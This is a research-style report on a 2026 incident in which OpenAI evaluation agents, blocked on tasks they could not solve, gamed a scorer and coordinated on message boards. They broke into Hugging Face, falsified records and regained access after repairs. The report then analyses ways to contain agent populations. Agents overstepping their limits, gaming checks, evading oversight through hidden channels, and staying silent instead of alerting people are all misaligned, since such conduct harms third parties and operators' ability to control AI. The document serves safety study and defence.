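Within hours of setting up a message board, the agents found a way to produce the correct flags. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, so hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool this check. They attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to find information about the scorer there.

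### From a note to an attack

The table combines METR's findings with the dates in OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | What agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | One left a note asking for a missing file; others found such notes and added their own | |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
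| 26–27 June | Some gained administrator rights over the package store | On-call staff investigated an alert and let the evaluation continue |
| 4–6 July | Their traffic made the store unavailable | OpenAI found the break-in and rebuilt the store, which erased the messages |
| 7 July | | OpenAI restarted the evaluations |
| 8 July | New agents reached the internet and set up new message boards | |
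| 10 July | One found working Hugging Face credentials in public and posted them | |
| 11 July | Agents read files on Hugging Face's servers, then ran commands there | |
| 12 July | Many runs ended at once, but other agents continued the attack | |
| 13 July | The last of them lost access to Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
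| 19 July | Agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigated an alert and began stopping the evaluation |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and disclosed it |

Erasing the messages did not stop agents from communicating. By the end of 8 July they had set up two new boards. The second became the main one, and the agent that founded it did not know about the first. The tendency to communicate may have survived in the research model's weights, because OpenAI had trained the model while agents were using the earlier board. OpenAI's repairs also left another way out to the internet, and agents were back online just after midnight on 8 July.

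OpenAI acknowledges that the existence and significance of the earlier board "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response when the evaluations restarted, even though some staff knew about the board.

Agents gained administrator-level access to several clusters of machines less than 13 hours after first running a command on Hugging Face's systems. In all, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process users' datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. The company later released a technical timeline. The programmer Willison (2026) called the attack "very sophisticated".

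OpenAI's alert on 19 July came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and it concerned the break-in at OpenAI itself. OpenAI's staff connected the two incidents the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials.

### A group that grew by recruitment

About 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, at most about 6%, assuming a total of at least 20,000.

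The group grew as agents that were already running found the board. OpenAI launched further batches of evaluation runs on 10 and 11 July, and some of the agents in them found it too. No agent had to copy a model's weights for the group to grow.

Fifty-three agents had posted within three hours of the first message and 76 within six hours, so growth had slowed. If each new member had brought in others, as in the epidemic models, growth would probably have sped up. The slowdown fits the Cooperative AI Foundation's point that agents probably found the board because they were already looking for ways to cheat. But two counts are weak evidence, and numbers rose again when OpenAI launched more runs.

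Participation in the attack spread much faster. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began joined it, some perhaps only briefly. The share taking part rose rapidly from about 20% once an agent had confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. The 700 attackers make up only 58% of all 1,200 agents, probably because that total includes agents that were active only before or after the main attack.

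Most agents joined without being ordered to. METR used AI agents to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
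| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

METR did not check these classifications in detail, but the gap between the first and fifth rows is large enough to suggest that more agents joined because of a shared problem than because they were instructed to.

### Coordinators and assignments

An agent started the main board to ask other agents for ideas after concluding that its task was impossible. Another agent with the same task took over its work and became the group's most prominent organiser.

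The successor sent hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that it issued about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods, with its share falling from nearly 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July. Agents that accepted its work often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received an assignment that traced back to the successor.

This arrangement was looser than an orchestrator with subagents. The successor could not withhold tools from other agents or make them obey, and it did not give most of the assignments. It was also not a main coordinator of the attack. One main coordinator was the first agent to run commands on Hugging Face's systems, and others organised agents into specialised "lanes". Stopping the successor alone would therefore probably not have prevented the attack. The founder had started the search for Hugging Face credentials,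 and any agent that made a useful discovery could attract followers.

Agents also improved the board as it filled up. Two of them separately invented personal mailboxes. The first mailbox never received a message, but other agents adopted the second version. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could verify the sender. Nineteen agents sent 429 signed messages that day, though at least one recipient acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

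*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that the incident also involved days of coordinated work by agents acting on their own. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached even with much more time. But the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, and METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped them and how much was a distraction.

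### Holds, vetoes and conflicts

Agents named owners for shared work and posted messages such as HOLD, STOP or VETO to avoid interfering with one another. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared while its owner, agent B, was not responding. Agent D had a spare copy but hesitated because only B was supposed to write to that location. D looked up how long another agent had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. B later returned and thanked D for taking over.

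The agents also used a veto to block an action on ethical grounds. One agent had gained access to someone else's email credentials and asked the board for consent to write to a researcher and request a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent complied. Yet the agent that cast the veto appears to be the same one that had helped with the break-in by finding and sharing the Hugging Face credentials.

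These rules worked only when agents chose to follow them. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none arrived. Another found that somebody had changed its repository despite a hold, and rushed to reverse the change before a job ran the wrong code.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments could ruin the run of the agent that carried them out. The successor appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One volunteer tried an experiment that might crash its environment, then stopped posting. Over the next ten minutes, the others concluded that it was permanently lost and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

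Recruiters could be insistent. When an agent tried to delay a promised experiment by two hours, another urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it had little to lose and that the result would help hundreds. The first agent decided to go ahead, though METR could not confirm that it did.

Many volunteers believed they were giving up very little because they had already seen their flag in a way they expected the scorer to punish. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," one wrote in its reasoning. "Sacrifice rational." Another agent, which had proposed an experiment to learn about the scorer, removed its own version minutes before submitting its work because the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit.

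Self-interest does not explain all of the agents' behaviour, however. They usually shared discoveries that did not clearly help with their own tasks, and METR did not notice any agent trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

### The agents that declined

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted this and then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

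METR describes one agent that worked out that another agent was probably behind some malicious datasets on Hugging Face, and decided not to take part. *Deviant Machines* (2026) quotes a later OpenAI account in which an agent called the break-in "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't". Other agents ruled out only some actions. One decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

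The agents that refused did not protect Hugging Face from the rest, because none of them alerted a person. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to reach anyone, while others posted their concerns on the message board.

### Why the activity fell

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running simultaneously. By early that day, all 11 agents that METR's analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone. The agents had not discussed a shared deadline, so METR suspects that an outside process ended the runs, but it does not know which process or why. The break-in had also revealed little about the scorer, which contributed to the decline.

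The remaining agents continued on a smaller scale. They downloaded private code early on 13 July, before Hugging Face cut them off. They then returned to OpenAI's package store and regained administrator rights there. A later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the practice of signing messages.

The agents' work also remained usable after they stopped running. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access.

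### What caused the attack

OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goal. It also found signs of the behaviour in earlier training.

The evidence for the first cause is strong. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks may be very hard, but METR cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. If that is right, some of the recorded solutions probably came from unintended methods.

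OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and it rarely gave up on a task, which gave agents more time to look for such methods. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the board. This helps explain how a minority of agents could become so active, though a larger budget also gave an agent more time to find the board by chance.

OpenAI bases its account of training on a review of the model's past reasoning. In one training task, an agent was asked to set the time on a social media post but had no proper way to do it. It gained administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and earned a reward. Such probing became more common over one training run. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. OpenAI believes that agents generalised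 from training with an official collaboration tool, which rewarded working together. It does not report a comparison with a model trained without those rewards, so it remains uncertain how much training contributed.

Two attempts to reproduce parts of the incident bear on this explanation. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), agents contacted others much more often when they were told in their instructions that they had been trained to collaborate. The paper calls this evidence crude, and an instruction is only a rough substitute for training. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reports that one configuration line listing a shared message board was enough to start agents coordinating. But none of the 233 agents that held keys opened the board, so no keys were passed between agents. A shared channel may therefore not be enough to produce an attack, even if it is enough to start agents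 communicating.

The accounts also differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. According to *Deviant Machines*, Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted the test's solutions. OpenAI's technical report likewise describes agents looking for answers online, but OpenAI's later account calls the episode "a failed metagame", because most agents already had the correct flag. METR's classification partly supports both explanations. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents it examined, and finding solutions or other agents' records was the main motive for about 30%. If they had known how the scoring worked, many could have cheated by submitting the flags they had, and would have had less reason to attack anyone.

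### What the investigators could not establish

METR's three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. To read the transcripts, they relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that these agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The investigators could not run the research model themselves. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR states that, except where noted, the redactions did not affect its conclusions.

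The choice of transcripts affected what METR could learn. OpenAI selected about 285 for METR's second visit, and these contained only around 30% of the activity related to the attack. The larger set it supplied for the third visit covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some agents had also tried to falsify records of their own actions, so METR cannot rule out undetected errors.

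METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI responded, or what agents did after 13 July. The main source on those questions is OpenAI, which built the models, ran the evaluation and missed the early warnings.

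## Limiting, separating and stopping many agents

Operators can limit a group of agents before it starts, keep the agents apart and watch them while they work, and shut them down if something goes wrong. Limits set beforehand work even if nobody notices a problem in time. But they cover only agents started through the operator's systems, and they don't stop agents from recruiting others. OpenAI itself started every agent that attacked Hugging Face, so a limit on agents creating other agents would not have prevented that attack.

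### A ceiling on the total

An activation budget is a fixed ceiling on how many agents may start in total, including those that have already finished. Refusing individual requests stops a population from growing only if it keeps the offspring mean, *m*, at or below 1. A budget works whatever *m* is, because every new agent uses up one of a fixed number of starts. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita simulated populations with an *m* of 2. Without a limit, about 90% of them reached 100,000 agents. With a budget of 4,096 starts, none did, which was certain in advance because 4,096 starts cannot produce 100,000 agents. This certainty is the reason to use a budget, since the operator doesn't need to know how many requests agents will make or people will approve.

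A budget can still allow too many agents. If each agent independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing serious damage, the chance that at least one of 4,096 agents will do so is 98%. With 100 agents, the chance is about 10%.

Caps on width and depth are a weaker substitute for a cap on the total number of agents. A width cap usually counts only the agents active at the same time, so a new agent can start whenever one finishes. A session that allows 20 agents at once, each working for ten minutes, can start 2,880 in a day. A depth cap limits the number of generations, but a parent can keep replacing children that have finished. The two caps limit the total only if the width cap counts every child an agent ever starts. With three children per agent and three levels below the first agent, the tree then has at most 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents.

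The whole tree also has to share one budget for starting new agents. If every new agent received ten starts of its own, the total would have no limit. A child's starts therefore have to come out of its parent's budget. For example, a parent with 100 starts left that gives 30 to a child keeps 70, so the total stays the same. The harness or another system that the agents can't tamper with has to keep the count.

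### Permissions that only shrink

A simple rule is to let an agent give its subagents only permissions that it has itself. No descendant then has a permission that the first agent lacked, however deep the tree grows. Takashita cites Progent, a system for controlling agents' tools, which can narrow an agent's permissions automatically but needs approval to widen them. Coding agents commonly give a subagent all of their own permissions, which follows the rule but leaves the subagent with as much access as its parent.

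Removing tools by name is not a dependable way to narrow an agent's permissions. Takashita asked a commercial coding agent to list its 143 tools and sort them by ten kinds of effect, such as writing a file or starting another agent. Takashita then checked whether the agent could still produce each effect without the tools listed under it. It could produce five of them through its shell, a tool that runs almost any command. The shell could not produce the other five, which included starting another agent and scheduling future work, because it lacked the credentials they required. The test covered one session of one agent, and the agent classified the tools from their descriptions.

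Operators also have to consider whether agents can change the rules their successors follow. Cadotte gives an example with three types of agent, in which types 0 and 1 are authorised and type 2 is not. At first, each type creates only its own type. One permitted edit makes type 0 create type 1, which is still allowed. A second edit, possible only after the first, makes type 1 create type 2. The original rules pass a safety test, and so do the rules after any single edit, but two edits in a row lead to unauthorised agents. A test therefore has to cover every sequence of permitted edits, unless the operator keeps the rules where agents cannot edit them.

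### Expiry unless renewed

An agent with a lease stops at a set time unless a person or a trusted program renews the lease. This stops agents that the operator has lost track of, which might otherwise run indefinitely. Short leases also slow growth in the number of agents. An agent that starts another every four hours on average will start an average of only 0.75 agents during a three-hour lease that nobody renews.

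The lease has to cover more than the running program. According to OpenAI, agents in the Hugging Face incident obtained year-long access tokens for the package store, which lasted far longer than any of their tasks. Takashita lists six kinds of effect that outlast a reset of the agent's context: changes to the code repository, changes to outside services, publications, messages, scheduled tasks and new agents. Scheduled tasks need particular attention because an agent can use one to restart itself.

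Takashita adds that removing the agent's network tools would have closed none of these six routes. This understates what isolation achieves, because the tools for messaging and outside services presumably need a network connection too, though the inventory lists them under other headings. Still, an operator who removes only the tools labelled as network access may leave most of the routes open.

### A register of agents and their parents

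A register records each agent's identity, parent, permissions and lease expiry, and the person responsible for it. If an agent has passed on a faulty instruction, the operator can use the register to find all its descendants and stop them together. Cadotte cites work by Zhu and Wang (2026) that verifies limits on authority in registered populations, even when agents replace one another or split into branches. This guarantee does not cover unregistered agents.

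Operators therefore need to compare the register with other records, such as bills and the account lists of the services that agents use. On 26 June, agents created two administrator accounts on OpenAI's package store. Those accounts would have appeared in the store's list of users but not in a register of the agents that OpenAI had started.

Names are also easy to imitate. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board. They created an account whose name looked the same as an administrator's but contained a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one. A register should therefore tie each identity to a credential that the harness issues and other agents cannot copy. Many of OpenAI's research workloads instead shared a single credential for the package store, which made it harder to tell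 which agent sent a request.

The register records who started whom, so it doesn't show recruitment. Someone has to look at what unrelated agents send each other to discover that they have begun to work together.

### Services that connect separate agents

Agents in separate sandboxes can still communicate through a service that they can all read and write. If 1,200 agents share one such service, it connects 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 pairs, even if no two agents have a direct link.

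OpenAI's first repairs show that such a service is difficult to close. On 5 and 6 July, its staff removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable parts of the store and restricted the requests that agents could make. Agents had previously exchanged messages in files, but on 8 July they began putting them in folder names. In June, agents had also exchanged messages on a second copy of the store's software.

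A package store only has to deliver software to agents. If nothing one agent sends to it is visible to another, the choice between files and folder names no longer matters. Operators can ensure this by giving each agent its own temporary copy of the store, or by letting agents read from the store but not write to it. Read-only access works only if reading leaves no trace that other agents can see.

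Some connecting services belong to other people. The wiki that Moody describes was outside OpenAI's systems, and agents in the Hugging Face attack stored files in a third party's account, using login details they had found in public. An operator can't redesign services it doesn't own, so it has to control which ones its agents can reach.

### Links that come and go

Blocking the links between two groups of agents is harder if the links change. Takashita gives the example of a defender who wants to keep nodes 0 and 1 apart from nodes 2 and 3. The nodes could be computers or agents.

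| Step | Working links | Links between the two halves |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0–1 and 2–3 | None |
| Odd | 0–2 and 1–3 | 0–2 and 1–3 |

A defender who inspects the network at an even step sees no link between the halves to block. Yet a message can travel from 0 to 1 at that step and from 1 to 3 at the next. To separate the halves without knowing the timetable, the defender has to block 0–2 and 1–3 permanently, although these links exist only half the time.

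In a larger version with 16,384 nodes and a 14-step cycle, an inspector would see no link between the halves 93% of the time, but would have to block 8,192 links to separate them. Watching for seven steps gives a 50% chance of seeing those links. A defender who knows the timetable needs to block only 585 links at a time on average, but fails completely if their clock is one step late.

Ordinary networks change much less. When Takashita compared daily records of the internet's main connections over two years, the links between two halves of the network totalled at most twice the number in a typical snapshot. The problem is therefore most serious in systems designed to change their links and in those where agents choose when to connect. If an agent can wait until an inspection is over before connecting, observing the system for only part of the time is useless.

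The alternative is to work out which paths the permissions allow, whether or not anyone has used them. Takashita tested this on a trading program with eight planted security holes. Checking all the permitted paths found all eight, while the program's existing test, which searched for forbidden names, found two. On another program, however, the checking tool at first reported three dangerous access points when there were 11, because it did not recognise some of the ways that program's parts communicated.

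### Watching the group as well as its members

An alarm that monitors each agent separately could miss activity that is obvious in the group's total, because each agent's share may look too small to matter. On the main message board in the Hugging Face attack, each agent sent an average of about a dozen messages and files a day, which could pass for ordinary use of a package store. Together the agents sent about 14,000 a day.

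Useful measurements of the group include the number of starts compared with the budget, the traffic through each shared service, and the number of agents that read the same new file. An operator could also look for agents with unrelated tasks that begin to use the same credential. OpenAI's monitoring detected a group effect only after heavy traffic from agents had made the package store unavailable.

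In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that agents' capabilities have grown faster than people's ability to detect a loss of control, and that people cannot contain what they cannot detect. This applies particularly to groups, because an operator's list may include every agent in a group but not the group itself.

### Defences against spread through files

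Separating agents does not help if an agent picks up a harmful instruction from a file it wrote earlier. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (May 2026), Zha and Wang tested defences against this on agent systems that regularly reread files of notes and tasks. They first attacked three widely available systems, which they did not name because the developers were still fixing them. In each system, one message from an ordinary account was enough for the attack to reach three agents without further human action.

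On one of the systems, researchers tried to stop the attack by restricting agents' ordinary permissions. Agents that could not send messages still saved the instruction, and agents that could not write files still passed it on. Only removing both permissions stopped both effects, but this also stopped the agents from doing their normal work.

The difficulty is that writing a note and reading it later are both legitimate. Zha and Wang's own defence, RTW-A, therefore controls the order of events and has four parts:

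- If outside content may have influenced a file, the agent cannot load that file back into its context while it has permission to take risky actions.
- Agents cannot change the files that hold their fixed instructions while they are running.
- Notes enter long-term memory only in a set format, after a check for planted instructions.
- After an agent has read something from outside, it loses risky permissions such as sending messages to other agents.

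RTW-A blocked every attack that Zha and Wang had demonstrated, and they report that normal work continued. But they applied it to only one of the three systems and have not published how much it slows agents down. They also prove that no instruction can complete the whole cycle under RTW-A. The proof assumes that the software intercepts every relevant read and correctly marks everything that outside content might have influenced, which is hard to do in practice.

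Taken literally, the last rule would also prevent an assistant that has just read a customer's email from replying until some outside check had cleared the reply. The defence tracks only content from outsiders, so a bad habit that starts among trusted agents, such as cheating on a faulty test, could still spread.

### Who can stop each kind of agent

Once agents are running, the means of stopping them depend on how they joined the group.

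| How the agent joined | Who can stop it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| As a permitted subagent | The operator, through the harness; the model provider, through the account | It may keep running after its orchestrator stops |
| By scaling up a deployment | The operator, or the cloud company that runs the servers | The agent in charge of scaling may replace copies as people stop them |
| As a harness on a model account | The model provider, the hosting company, or whoever pays the bills | It may switch to another provider |
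| With an open-weight model on other computers | The owner of each machine, or its hosting company | No model provider can cut it off, and the owners may not know about it |
| With its own copied weights | The owner of the computers, usually a data centre | The developer has no switch once the weights have left |
| By recruitment | The operator of each recruit, and the owner of the service they use to communicate | The recruits can move to another service |

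The order of these steps matters. If a managing agent is instructed to keep ten copies running, it will replace any copy the operator stops, so the operator first has to take away its permission to start more.

Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems by who has the authority to act. In some, one organisation governs every agent and can stop them all. In others, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and each can stop only its own agents. In open environments such as the public internet, no central authority exists. Permitted subagents and scaled-up deployments normally belong to the first and simplest case. An agent that installs itself on strangers' computers creates the third and hardest case, in which its original operator may have no power to stop it.

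Responding to the Hugging Face attack required action from more than one organisation, even though a single company, OpenAI, ran all the agents. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop them from running.

### Copies without a single switch

No provider can cut off copies that run open-weight models. Guan and colleagues point out that refusals and usage limits on commercial platforms are irrelevant to a worm of this kind, and that it has no single point of control whose removal would stop it from spreading. If 499 of 500 owners remove the copy on their machine, the last copy can start spreading again. A builder can include a stop signal, as the Xerox researchers did with their worms, but an attacker has no reason to.

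The copies in Guan and colleagues' design depend on one scarce resource, the machines with GPUs that answer questions for weaker machines. Cleaning or isolating the GPU machines would disable many other copies, at least until those copies found a replacement. The owners and hosts of GPU machines are therefore better placed to slow a population of copies than most other machine owners.

Guan and colleagues also recommend better detection, faster patching, network isolation, and "zero trust", which requires a computer to prove its identity for every connection, even inside a company's own network. They suggest adapting their worm to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker uses them. Patching a single flaw was enough to halt older worms with a fixed list of attacks, but it would not stop a worm that devises a new attack for each machine.

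These measures don't have to remove every copy immediately. In Guan and colleagues' test network, 39% of attempts succeeded. If patching and isolation reduced that share to 10%, and each success added one copy, defenders could shrink the population by removing slightly more than 10% of the copies in the time one attempt takes.

### The cost of delay

A population that doubles every two hours grows 64-fold in twelve hours, so ten agents would become 640. In a full day it grows 4,096-fold, enough for a single agent to use up Takashita's whole budget.

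Delay can also let a population grow too large for responders to shrink. At this rate of growth, 10 agents add about 3.5 per hour and 640 agents add about 222 per hour. If responders can stop 50 an hour, they can shrink the population only while it has fewer than about 144 members. A population that starts with 10 agents passes that size in less than eight hours. Doubling the responders' speed would give them only two more hours.

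The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not multiply like this, but the delays were much longer than twelve hours. OpenAI took the package store offline eight days after the alert on 27 June. In July, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers nine days before OpenAI began to contain the incident.

### OpenAI's planned remedies

In its technical report, OpenAI sets out changes to its security, its monitoring, its training of models and its response to incidents. The most relevant to groups of agents are:

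- **Separation.** High-risk agents run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that they share.
- **Monitoring.** Automated monitors read agents' reasoning and actions, with the aim of covering every workload in which a model can use tools. OpenAI is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them.
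- **Stopping.** New tools will let staff halt evaluations by type of workload, type of agent or task. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers an alert.
- **Responsibility.** A new procedure will define who can pause or end an activity, and will treat unauthorised coordination between agents as a possible reason to escalate.

The monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In that hour, a population that doubles every two hours would grow by about 41%. The rule also makes pausing the default when staff are unsure whether a serious alert is false, whereas in June the on-call staff let the evaluation continue when it was unclear how serious the problem was.

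OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company is judging the monitor against an incident it already understands. A rule to pause when in doubt also works only if false alarms are rare, and OpenAI does not give a false-alarm rate.

Simpler measures may also help. In preliminary experiments, agents attacked systems outside their task less than 1% as often with the harness and standing instructions of OpenAI's commercial coding product as with the plainer versions OpenAI uses for research. The comparison doesn't show how the agents would behave after reading messages from hundreds of other agents.

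### Whether an unauthorised group could survive a shutdown

METR examined a similar risk before the attack. In its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, it assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, based on non-public information about how the companies used them. METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

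According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden one of significant size from an active investigation or made one withstand a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down. METR found the agents weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent than at programming tasks with easily checked results. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

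The reassuring part of this conclusion depends on the company trying to shut the agents down, which its staff are unlikely to do if they do not recognise that the group exists or that it is dangerous. For most of the attack on Hugging Face two months later, nobody attempted a determined shutdown of the agents responsible.

### A bound on harm when the rules change

Most of these measures leave some chance that an unauthorised copy will appear. Cadotte derives an upper limit on the total harm to expect from such escapes, even if the rules for creating agents change during a run. "Harm" here means any cost that the operator chooses to count, such as hours spent isolating copies. The limit is

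expected harm ≤ *B* + *e* × *h* × (*W* + *S*) / (1 − *g*).

*W* is the number of authorised agents at the start, possibly weighted by type, and *S* is the total number added from outside. Under every permitted rule, the expected number in the next generation, excluding those additions, is at most *g* times the current number, where *g* is below 1. Dividing by 1 − *g* adds up all the generations. Each authorised agent has, on average, at most one opportunity per generation to produce an unauthorised copy. Each opportunity produces one with probability at most *e*, and each unauthorised copy adds at most *h* units of harm. *B* is any harm counted even without an escape.

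In Cadotte's example, a service starts with 100 authorised agents divided between two pools. Each agent makes one attempt to create a successor and then leaves. Under rule A, only agents in pool 1 can create an authorised successor, which joins pool 2. Rule B allows only the reverse. An attempt that the rule allows succeeds at most three quarters of the time, so *g* is 0.75 and the expected number of attempts over the whole run is at most

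100 / (1 − 0.75) = 400.

An attempt in pool 1 has a 1% chance of producing an unauthorised copy that takes four units of work to isolate. In pool 2 the chance is 5%, but isolating the copy takes only one unit. The expected work per attempt is therefore 0.04 units in pool 1 and 0.05 in pool 2. The higher figure gives a limit of 400 × 0.05 = 20 units.

A cruder calculation takes the highest probability from one pool and the highest cost from the other, giving 400 × 0.05 × 4 = 80 units. Both limits are valid, but the higher one is based on a combination of probability and cost that neither pool has. If opening the first case of the run adds one unit of cost, the limit of 20 rises to 21.

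Checking each rule by itself would underestimate the expected cost. If only one rule applies throughout, successors land in a pool where agents cannot create more, so the expected number of attempts is at most 175 and the expected cost is at most 8.75 units. But if all 100 agents start in pool 2 and the operator alternates the rules, beginning with B, the expected cost can reach 18.3 units. The limit of 20 covers every schedule, including those that respond to what the agents have done so far.

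To use the result, an operator needs evidence that each of its conditions holds. The same *g* must hold under every rule and every permitted change to the rules. The limit on the chance of escape must hold regardless of what happened earlier in the run, which is difficult to show for agents that learn from failed attempts. The total number of agents added from outside must also be finite. If the service in the example admitted one new agent every generation, the expected cost would keep rising by at least 0.04 units per generation. Staff in the example also isolate each unauthorised copy before it can reproduce; otherwise, the operator would need a separate limit on the copies' descendants.

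Limiting isolation work does not by itself limit harm to people. If every serious failure involved at least 200 units of this work, and the expected amount were 20 units, the chance of a serious failure would be at most 20/200, or 10%. Failures that cause no isolation work need a separate limit. Cadotte points out that authorised agents can also harm people, so a population could obey every rule on reproduction and still be dangerous.

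## What is gained and lost by giving agents more freedom

Agents work more slowly when they must wait for approval, and they cannot use shared services that are closed to them. Operators accept these drawbacks to keep control. But some changes make a group of agents both easier to control and better at its job.

### When control has a price

A group's capability is how often it succeeds, how quickly and at what cost. Its controllability is what share of its actions people or their monitoring software observe, how long people need to stop the group, and what share of its agents obey an order to stop. The table uses invented figures to compare three ways of running the same job.

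| Design | Tasks completed | Time | Cost | Actions seen | Time to stop | Agents that obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 70% | 6 hours | $500 | 20% | 30 minutes | 90% |
| Automatic tests and a full log | 80% | 6 hours | $500 | 95% | 2 minutes | 99% |
| A person approves every action | 82% | 40 hours | $2,500 | 100% | 1 minute | 100% |

A company that uses the first design can switch to the second without losing anything. Switching from the second to the third is a trade-off, because the extra control takes another 34 hours and $2,000. Operators have to give something up for more control only if their current design is already efficient, meaning that no available alternative is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. They seldom know whether their design is efficient, since they have usually tried only a few.

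Better tools can reduce the drawbacks of control but probably cannot eliminate them. Review takes time or computation that could have gone into the work. Agents are also sometimes useful because they try things nobody had thought of, and people cannot list such actions as permitted in advance.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published a law about the least that any controller needs. If every disturbance requires a different response, a controller must have at least as many responses as there are disturbances to get the same outcome every time. More generally, with *D* disturbances and *R* responses, the number of different outcomes is at least

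*D* / *R*,

provided that the same response to two different disturbances always leads to two different outcomes.

Suppose jobs need one, two, three or four agents, and an operator has to supply exactly the right number. If the operator can start agents only in groups of two or four, the best policy leaves no agent idle on jobs that need two or four, and one idle on jobs that need one or three. That gives two outcomes, which is the number of job sizes (four) divided by the number of group sizes (two). The operator can match every job exactly only if all four group sizes are available.

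The law does not show that people cannot control thousands of agents, even though the agents can go wrong in more ways than anyone has responses for. If the operator only wants to stop every agent, cutting the power has the same outcome whatever the agents were doing, so the proviso fails and one response is enough. The operator needs more responses to correct faults while keeping the work going, because one fault may call for a new instruction and another for withdrawing a login.

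The number of agents is also a poor guide to the number of disturbances. A thousand copies that make the same mistake may need only one correction. Operators can reduce the number of possible disturbances by taking away agents' tools, and can add responses through software. But even with enough responses available, an operator may not notice a problem or choose the right response in time.

### What a supervisor adds to a team

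*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured what is gained and lost with different arrangements of agents. The researchers, mostly at Google, ran nine models on six sets of tasks, including financial research, web searches and programming. They gave single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

Agents in the independent teams exchanged no messages, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In the central teams, an orchestrator checked the results. Agents in the peer-to-peer teams debated until they agreed. The hybrid teams had an orchestrator and some messages between peers. The third column of figures is derived from the first.

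| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Turns per task | Failures relative to one agent | Error amplification in transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Central | 46.3% | 27.7 | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Peer-to-peer | 47.7% | 26.1 | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Teams whose agents checked one another's work, through an orchestrator or by debate, had a success rate about ten percentage points higher than teams whose agents worked independently. But this only brought them back to the level of a single agent, which needed about a quarter as many turns.

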